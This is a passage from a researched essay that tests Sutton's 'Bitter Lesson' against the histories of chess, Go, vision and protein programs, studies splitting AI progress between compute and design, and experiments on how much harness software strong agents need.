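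Sutton never meant in "The Bitter Lesson" that bigger computers were enough, so this project is consistent with the essay. In a 2025 interview for IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he said that more computing power helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. The argument for Oak Lab also extends the essay's second conclusion. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, engineers can't teach a system everything in advance, just as they can't write everything in by hand. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like, because earlier training couldn't have covered it. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

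When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems could do AI research, Sutton said it was an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years. His forecast about language models is easier to test, and Silver has started a company that may do so. The company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver is already proving that such agents can find non-human ways to reason about unsolved problems, but Sequoia is an investor in the company.

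## Do chess, Go, vision and proteins bear it out?

We can check Sutton's account of the past against papers by the people who built the systems, though it will take years to find out whether he is right about language models. Chess is a good place to start because he leaves out half of how the winning program worked.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Sutton, it relied on "massive, deep search", which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess.

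Chess programs of this type try out sequences of moves and score the final positions with an evaluation function, assuming that each player will choose their best moves. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level at worst. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook. It can drop the second move without examining any other replies. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking ahead four moves by each side produces about 2.3 trillion sequences. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning gives the same answer after about 3 million.

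Deep Blue used 480 custom chips to examine 100 to 200 million positions a second. One of Hsu's original goals for its predecessor, Deep Thought, was very much in the spirit of the bitter lesson. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that he wanted to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster.

But the chips also held a lot of chess knowledge. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. An "extended book" summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and gave bonuses to moves that strong players had often chosen. If the bonus was large enough, Deep Blue could play the move without searching.

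The matches with Kasparov don't show whether Deep Blue's speed or its chess knowledge mattered more. Deep Blue lost the first, in 1996, by 4 points to 2 and won the second by 3.5 to 2.5. Between the two, IBM roughly doubled its speed but also added more than 1,500 features, some to fix weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, credit the victory to a massively parallel system of expert rules and good use of grandmaster games. They also point out that the mathematician Claude Shannon had expected brute force to produce a weak player at best, so Sutton is right that search achieved more than people expected. He is also right about the rival approach, which examined only a few sensible moves, as people do, and had already fallen behind in the 1970s. But Deep Blue is a poor example of a program winning without human knowledge.

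### AlphaZero and today's Stockfish

For the next twenty years, the strongest chess programs combined fast search with hand-built evaluation, and programs that learned their evaluation were weaker. One early attempt, NeuroChess, won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess, an ordinary program. This changed with AlphaZero, which was trained without any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

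AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search then explores promising moves, returning most often to those that keep turning out well. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, but 60% of the search goes to it. Training nudges the network's figure towards 60% and its forecast towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better estimates, so it produces better targets for the network to learn from.

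AlphaZero started with random play and passed Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the practice games. After nine hours and 44 million practice games, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but did much more arithmetic on each one.

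Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an artificial limit of one minute per move. DeepMind repeated the experiment under fairer conditions for the version published in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

People still supplied the rules of chess, a network laid out like the board, and minor details such as how long a game can last. The learning procedure was general enough that AlphaZero also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost the same settings, but it needed a separate network for each game. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

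Stockfish has since overtaken programs of AlphaZero's type. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network of a type the programmer Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the program updates the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search. In 2024 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation function. Much of the network's training data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

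The knowledge in Deep Blue's 8,000 features has therefore gone, as Sutton would expect. But people still write Stockfish's search, which is full of rules of thumb about which moves to examine first and which to examine less deeply. Volunteers propose changes and lend their computers to test them over tens of thousands of games. With this search and a learned evaluation, Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since 2020.

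### Go without human games

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is much harder to write down what makes a position good. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016, a version of it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), then removed the human games from training. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and took only the stones on the board as input. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 processors while the older version used 48.

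A longer run of 40 days allowed a better test. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. These are the programs' ratings with five seconds per move, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
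|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

The human games helped at first. DeepMind trained the same type of network to imitate experts, and this network was stronger than the self-taught one early on and remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Sutton describes this pattern, and Go is his best case.

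Even so, human ideas mattered. A newer network design added more than 600 rating points, and using one network instead of two to choose moves and judge positions added about 600 more. Each improvement was larger than the 327-point gap between Master and Zero. Neither idea was about Go, so both are compatible with the lesson, but they show that a general method can depend heavily on its designers.

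AlphaGo Zero also kept some knowledge of the game. Besides the rules and the scoring system, its designers used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, which let them turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero also played chess, which isn't symmetrical in the same way, so it did without this trick. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. It had played about four times as many practice games, so extra experience probably made up for the missing knowledge.

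Learning everything from scratch takes a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things a beginner learns. A ladder is a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. In 2019 the programmer David Wu built KataGo, which also learned by playing against itself but used about fifty times less computation than comparable programs. Much of the saving came from general improvements, but some came from giving the network information about Go, including where the ladders were. Built-in knowledge can still be useful to people who can't afford thousands of processors.

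### MuZero and the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position would follow each move in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned a substitute for the rules.

MuZero turns the board into a long list of numbers. One part of its network takes this list and a possible move and produces a new list. Another part uses the new list to predict the best next move and the likely winner. Training improves these predictions, but the numbers don't have to describe an actual board. If a distant pawn has no effect on the result, MuZero can leave it out. This fits Sutton's second conclusion, that people should not decide how a mind represents the world.

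MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games, where it had no perfect simulator to plan with.

MuZero learned "without the rules" only in a limited sense. It received a list of legal moves before each real move, but not before the moves it imagined. Its designers chose how to encode chess moves, including pawn promotions. A program that knew the rules ran the practice games and reported who had won. MuZero would have had much more trouble if it had needed to discover what counts as winning from a few hundred games.

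More search helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it kept improving as its search time rose from the tenth of a second per move it had in training to ten seconds. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off after about 100 simulated sequences, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate and searching further with a faulty model adds little.

### From SIFT to AlexNet

Computer vision had no rules to search through, so its history is about learning. SIFT, which the computer scientist David Lowe introduced in 1999, is a clever hand-made way of describing images. It finds distinctive points, such as corners and blobs, that show up at several levels of blur. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each point and measures everything else relative to that direction, so rotating the picture makes little difference. It divides the area around the point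 into 16 squares and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions within each square. The result is 128 numbers that stay nearly the same when the camera moves or the light changes.

To recognise a cat, a program in the 2000s would collect thousands of such descriptions from an image, summarise them and pass the summary to a learning algorithm. People had designed the features, and the program learned only how to combine them.

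In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used SIFT and other hand-designed features.

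The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on additional images. A single network trained on the standard 1.2 million images had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and took five or six days to train on two gaming graphics cards.

AlexNet learned its own features, but it also relied on human knowledge. Its designers used convolution, which greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to an equally large grid of units needs 100 million weights, while a 5-by-5 detector reused at every position needs 25. The designers also trained the network on mirror images and shifted copies of the photographs, so that it would learn to recognise a cat whichever way it faced. People had labelled every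 photograph by hand.

Sutton says of the older methods that "today all this is discarded". This is true of object recognition, but programs that make 3D models of buildings from photographs were still using SIFT when he wrote. That task depends on finding the same point in two pictures, which SIFT was designed to do.

### When convolution stopped helping

A network that can learn its own features may also be able to learn what convolution builds in. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested this in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats them like words in a sentence. It uses the same general design as language models and starts with almost no information about which squares are neighbours.

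After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images, the two were about level, and with 300 million, the Vision Transformer did better. Its largest version reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet and took about a quarter as much computation to train as a convolutional network that reached 87.5% after training on the same 300 million images. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained in a different way, reached about 88.5%. In a separate test on subsets of the 300 million images, a convolutional network was well ahead of the Vision Transformer with 9 million images and behind it with 90 million.

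An example shows why the order reversed. Suppose a cat can appear in any of 100 places in a picture. A network with convolution can learn what a cat looks like in one place and recognise it in the other 99. A network without convolution may need pictures of cats in all 100 places. Given those pictures, it can learn everything that convolution would have built in. It can also learn exceptions, for example that a patch of blue at the top of a photograph is more likely to be sky than the same patch at the bottom. Inductive bias is therefore a substitute for data. It helps most when data is scarce, and becomes a handicap if it is slightly wrong and there is enough data to reveal the error.

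But later results make it doubtful that convolution is a handicap. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with as much computation as the largest Vision Transformers had used. The networks reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as the transformers. So the advantage of convolution disappeared with scale, but convolution did not hold the networks back. Transformers' disadvantage on smaller datasets could also be overcome. In 2020 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook successfully trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet alone, supplying the knowledge its design lacked through training, by altering the pictures in many ways and having it learn from the outputs of a convolutional network.

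### Proteins

Sutton did not discuss proteins, so they are a fairer test of his claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Marr had suggested that there might be no simple theory for predicting this shape. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that the organisers knew but kept secret. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

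AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures, but its designers also built in a lot of biology and geometry:

- It compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together, they probably touch, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other.
- It estimates how every pair of amino acids relates, and checks pairs against each other in threes. If A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
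- It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn. The calculation gives the same shape whichever way round the whole protein is.

On a strict reading of the bitter lesson, AlphaFold 2 should not have won, because its design contained human knowledge. But earlier methods contained even more, such as formulas for the forces between atoms, and AlphaFold 2 replaced much of that with learning.

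AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, went further in the same direction by dropping the rigid pieces and the special treatment of rotation. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and learns to move them into place. It is trained on each molecule in many random orientations, so it learns that orientation doesn't matter. These changes made the system simpler and allowed it to handle DNA and drug molecules as well as proteins. On a standard test of how drug molecules attach to proteins, it was right about 76% of the time, compared with about 52% for a widely used physics-based program that was given the protein's true shape.

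Removing the knowledge led to errors. In 4.4% of cases in that test, AlphaFold 3 produced a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It also sometimes put atoms on top of each other. It still used the checks on groups of three and the comparison with related proteins.

In 2025 researchers at Apple removed the checks on groups of three as well. Their program, SimpleFold, uses only general-purpose transformer layers and performed nearly as well as the best specialised systems. But most of its 9 million training examples were structures predicted by AlphaFold and similar programs, so it may have learned from them some of the knowledge its designers left out.

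OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models, which weren't built for protein work, can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a summary by the news site UA.News. DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProteo had success rates of 9% to 88% in 2024, depending on the target, but the comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different targets. Specialised models also helped GPT-6.2 by supplying amino acid sequences and choosing which candidates to test. A general model can therefore do work that used to require a specialised one, but it isn't yet clear whether it could do that work as well without specialised models.

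Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson and expect that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that folds them. But they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins, because one that also has to fold laundry must divide its capacity between the two. The move from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 fits their expectation that builders will need less knowledge of proteins. Their argument for specialization is less certain. It rests partly on a theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, but real problems have much in common, and learning chemistry and programming may help a model design proteins.

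### What if feedback is slow?

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because it took a fraction of a second to find out who had won. Feedback is much slower in many important problems. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that purely data-driven methods run into a fundamental limit when feedback takes hours or weeks. ("FIL" stands for "feedback information loop", the time between making a prediction and finding out whether it was right.) A million rounds of feedback would take 114 years at an hour each, and over 19,000 years at a week each.

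They conclude that human knowledge becomes valuable again, because it raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose one chemical recipe in 1,000 works. A laboratory that can test 1,000 recipes has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, but a laboratory that can test only ten has a 1% chance. If an expert's advice improves the odds to one in 20, ten tests give a 40% chance.

This argument has merit, but the figure of 114 years assumes that the rounds happen one after another. AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in about 200 batches of 25,000. If each game had taken a day and all the games in a batch had run at once, the training would have taken less than seven months. The main obstacle is often the cost of running thousands of experiments at once, which is enormous for clinical trials but may fall for automated laboratories.

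Proteins show another way around the problem of slow feedback. Finding a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but biologists had been doing it for decades and storing the results, so AlphaFold 2 could check its predictions against them instantly. Slow feedback is a much bigger problem in fields that have no such archive.

In an experiment, Rozanov and colleagues also asked language models to write fast code for graphics processors, which takes minutes to test. In one condition, the models saw the result of each attempt and tried again. In the other, they also received hints that followed the order in which an expert works, getting the code to compile, then to run, then to give correct answers, and only then making it faster. The hints helped all six models write correct code. The best, gpt-oss-120b, went from 21% to 33%. But the hints made little reliable difference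 to the real goal, which was how many programs were faster than the standard version.

The experiment doesn't test the main claim, because the researchers never varied how long the feedback took. And their own control study supports Sutton. They compared an ordinary model from the Qwen family with a version that had extra training on code:

| Model | Correct without hints | Correct with hints |
|---|---|---|
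| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 23% |

The hints multiplied the ordinary model's score by six but barely helped the one that had seen more code. Extra training alone also worked better than hints alone. The researchers reasonably interpret this as evidence that human knowledge matters when data is scarce. But the Vision Transformer showed the same pattern, so this result isn't an exception to the bitter lesson. Slow feedback makes data accumulate more slowly, so built-in knowledge stays useful for longer. In medicine or materials science, that could be decades, and someone who needs a drug in the meantime should use all the knowledge available.

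### Did Sutton choose the cases that fit?

The table sets out what people contributed in each case and how well it supports the claim that search and learning beat hand-built knowledge.

| Case | What people built in | What search or learning supplied | Does it support the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 8,000 evaluation features, opening books | up to 200 million positions a second | partly, since it needed both |
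| AlphaZero, 2017 | rules, board layout | evaluation and choice of moves | strongly |
| Stockfish today | many rules of thumb for searching | evaluation | mostly |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | rules, scoring, symmetries | evaluation and choice of moves | strongly |
| MuZero, 2019 | legal moves at each real turn, encoding of moves | a substitute for the rules, evaluation | strongly |
| AlexNet, 2012 | convolution, labels, altered copies of images | visual features | strongly |
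| Vision Transformer, 2020 | division into squares, labels | how parts of an image relate | yes, with enough data |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | geometry, comparison with related proteins | how sequence determines shape | partly |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | less geometry, the same comparison | more of the geometry | mostly |
| GPT-6 protein design, 2026 | help from specialised models | general reasoning and coding | probably, but it is early |

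Sutton did not say how he chose his four cases, and all four offer conditions in which search and learning should do well. Chess and Go have exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Speech and vision have huge numbers of recordings and pictures, and people can easily supply the right answers. All four are also famous successes, and few people write histories of the general methods that failed. In 1997 someone could have used NeuroChess and Deep Blue to argue that learning would not work in chess.

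Sutton also leaves out the areas where hand-built rules succeeded so completely that people stopped calling them AI. Calculators, compilers and tax software all follow rules that someone wrote down, and nobody would replace them with a neural network that is sometimes wrong. Programs that check AI-written proofs also apply logical rules that people wrote by hand. Hand-built rules work well when people know the complete rules and need exact answers. Sutton's cases are all tasks that people can perform but can't fully explain how they do.

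Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019, so later cases are a fairer test because he couldn't have selected them. MuZero, the Vision Transformer, the new Stockfish and AlphaFold 3 all replaced hand-built parts with learned ones. Weather forecasting moved the same way. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, which had learned from 39 years of weather records, beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. However, those records were made by combining observations with a physics model, so much of what GraphCast learned came from the older approach.

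These later cases are also famous successes, so they don't prove that the lesson holds everywhere. To measure how often it holds, someone would have to list a broad range of problems in advance, record how well each approach was doing, and check again years later. But the later cases changed in a consistent enough direction that the selection of famous successes is unlikely to be the only explanation.

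## How much of the progress came from computation, and how much from human design?

When a learned part replaces a hand-built one, people may still do as much design work as before, only elsewhere. This was Brooks's main objection to Sutton in 2019.

### Brooks's reply

One of Brooks's examples was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a vision network for self-driving cars mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the object, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of training pictures. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for the light, or they could collect and label far more pictures. Brooks thought the second option built in just as much human knowledge as the first. He called it "sleight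 of hand", because people would still be doing the work, by collecting and labelling pictures instead of designing the correction.

He found more of this relocated work in the layout of networks (convolution was his first example), in training procedures, and in the special chips that run trained networks cheaply. He concluded that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution uses, including ingenuity, money and electricity.

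Some of his worries now look exaggerated. He expected new problems to keep requiring new networks and new chips, but variants of one design, the transformer, now handle text, pictures and proteins. He also thought training had become so expensive that it was "not a sustainable model" for progress, but companies kept paying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

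Meanwhile, training a language model to a given level of ability has become much cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares two models with the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the first, GPT-2, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat recently matched its score for $73. An individual can now afford to train the kind of model that only a well-funded laboratory was training when Brooks wrote, although individuals are less able than ever to afford to train the leading models.

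Brooks was right that these systems need far more examples than people do and use a lot of power. His central claim, that AI still takes no less human ingenuity, only applied in different places, is harder to check, but several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress came from computation.

### Computing power in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted a straight line showing how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

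| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more rating points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | 18 to 22 per forecast length | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73% to 94% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |

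The protein figure is weak, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information about the computing power they had used.

The last column also overstates the contribution of computing power. Suppose computers double in speed every year, which adds 50 points to a chess program's rating, and programmers' new ideas add another 50. The rating then rises by 100 points with each doubling of computing power, so computing power statistically accounts for 100% of the variation, even though the programmers' ideas produced half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also point out that engineers' experiments, such as giving a weather model extra time, show that more computation improves the results. But these experiments don't show that computation produced all of the gains that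 the table attributes to it.

A better test is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to do that three years later. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test of programs that check whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. In that field, human design contributed about as much as better hardware over two decades.

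The chess and Go results also support Brooks's point about cost. Each further gain of about 240 points takes ten times as much computation, so continued gains are affordable only while computation keeps getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law breaks down.

### Effective compute

Swapping methods and hardware for language models is expensive because each combination requires training a model from scratch. Most researchers have instead worked from published results, using a measure called *effective compute*. A new method that gets the same score with half the compute counts as a doubling of effective compute.

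For example, suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and adopts such a method. Its effective compute is now 200 units, because the old method would have needed 200 to do as well. If the laboratory also increases its hardware to 400 units, its effective compute reaches 800, three doublings from where it started. One doubling came from better design and two came from more hardware, so design gets a third of the credit.

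Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with the formula from Hoffmann's team, in which a model's loss depends on its size and the amount of training text, and let each unit of size and text count for more every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

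From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times from better methods, while the compute that laboratories used grew about a million times. That is roughly 14 doublings from methods and 20 from compute, so compute gets a little under 60% of the credit. A second estimate, which compared particular pairs of models, gave compute 60% to 95%.

These figures look more exact than they are. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of 22,000 times between any two models in their data. Anson Ho later reviewed his own estimate and several others in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and found error ranges from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is that better methods and data now give a tenfold gain each year, but he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

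This range is wide enough to change whether compute or software contributed more. If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves twofold, compute accounts for 70% of the progress. That share falls to 41% if software improves tenfold, and to 29% if it improves fiftyfold.

The answer also depends on the kind of progress. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The leading model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the leading model at the start, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5.

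But design mattered much more when Mertens and colleagues looked for the model that needed the least compute to reach a modest fixed score. The compute required fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Even within one company, some models used compute 40 times as efficiently as others. The results for the best models depend partly on outside estimates of how much compute companies used, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. Still, it seems that over that period companies achieved higher scores mostly by using more compute, and that design mostly helped them reach a given score with less.

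### Ideas that need scale

All of these calculations treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, assuming that an idea that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models and changing their ingredients one at a time. Most of the well-known refinements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but using the refinements together gave only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the team couldn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

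Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

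If this trend continues up to the scale of 2023, the early transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and training text, as Hoffmann's team did, reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else together by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, which save more computation at larger scales.

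The exact figures are not very reliable. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Revisions to the paper have already halved the total from 6,930, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes. But the finding that transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs do is plausible, since other researchers had seen the same thing in speech recognition.

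If it is right, nobody can divide the credit cleanly. Here are some invented test scores for two designs:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 10 | 20 |
| New design | 12 | 60 |

Moving from the old design with little compute to the new design with much compute adds 50 points. If the compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the new design adds 40. If the new design comes first, it adds 2 points and the compute adds 48. Design therefore gets 80% of the credit or 4%, depending on the order. Ho and colleagues handled this by averaging over the possible orders, which here gives design 42%. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that 38 of the 50 points appear only when both changes happen together.

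Estimates of how fast methods are improving have the same problem. In the hypothetical from the forum post on algorithmic progress, everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and invents nothing else for seven years. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a researcher using the approach of Ho and colleagues would still report steady "algorithmic progress" over those years. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but by 0% when compared with ordinary transformers.

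Brooks and Sutton can therefore both cite the transformer as support. People had to invent it, and without it much of the later spending on compute would have achieved far less. But it contains no rules about grammar or the world, and it succeeded mainly because compute kept growing. Inventions like it are also hard to recognise, because an idea that needs scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Researchers therefore need a lot of compute to find out which of their designs are good.

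### Work that moved into the data

Brooks's claim that human work had moved into the training data has held up best. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, six years of improvement in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with only 3.7 for six years of improvement in recipes.

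The 2019 training data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, people were drawing on the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it kept training from breaking down as models grew, which does not show up as a saving in small models. They also suspect that large models depend less on the quality of their data, since they have more capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the ratio could be quite different for programming or mathematics.

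Beren Millidge had reached a similar conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought better algorithms were starting to contribute more. He partly credited data even for the recent success of reinforcement learning, because language models had first become good enough to earn some reward on their own. Companies' spending also suggests that data is important. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

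Not all of this work is hand-built knowledge of the kind Sutton objects to. A program that filters web pages works the same way for chemistry and cookery, and nobody has to write down any chemistry. Paying chemists to write example answers is much closer to what Lenat's staff did for Cyc, except that the model can generalise from the answers.

### How much harness does an agent need?

By 2026 people were also building knowledge into the software around a model. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing what went wrong. The software around it, called a harness or scaffolding, may control which attempts to develop further, what information to keep, and when to hand work to another copy of the model. A complicated harness contains its designers' beliefs about how to do the task well.

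*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested whether those beliefs help in machine-learning engineering. Its main tasks came from past competitions on Kaggle, where people try to build the program that makes the best predictions from a set of data. An agent wins a medal if it does well enough against the human entrants. Earlier studies had used different models and hardware for different harnesses, so nobody could tell whether the model, the hardware or the harness had made the difference. Brilliantov and colleagues kept the model, the hardware and the time limit the same, and added one layer of the harness at a time.

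By far the largest improvement came from letting the model read files and run commands itself, instead of only writing a script for other software to run. After that, the extra layers did little:

- **Search rules.** The researchers tried four ways of choosing which earlier attempt to build on, including always taking the best one and starting afresh each time. None was significantly better than the others.
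- **A single long session.** They then removed the search rules and let one agent work for 24 hours, with a brief prompt to continue whenever it stopped. This version, which they named Malena, won more medals than any of the search rules.
- **Teams of agents.** On a set of 14 tasks, Malena won medals 55.7% of the time. Letting it delegate to helpers gave 45.2%, and running three copies side by side gave 52.4%. When the three copies could also send one another messages, the rate fell to 33.3%.

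Brilliantov and colleagues next compared Malena with four published harnesses from other teams. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. With other strong models, it was either ahead or not significantly different. The researchers concluded that elaborate harnesses around strong models bring little benefit for the effort, and they themselves connected this finding to Sutton's essay. They also cited a study of 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses, which found no significant improvement when the model was held fixed.

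An examination of the agents' work showed that Malena was already doing much of the search that other harnesses impose. It built one general solution, kept reusing the parts that worked, tried some unusual techniques, and focused on raising its score towards the end.

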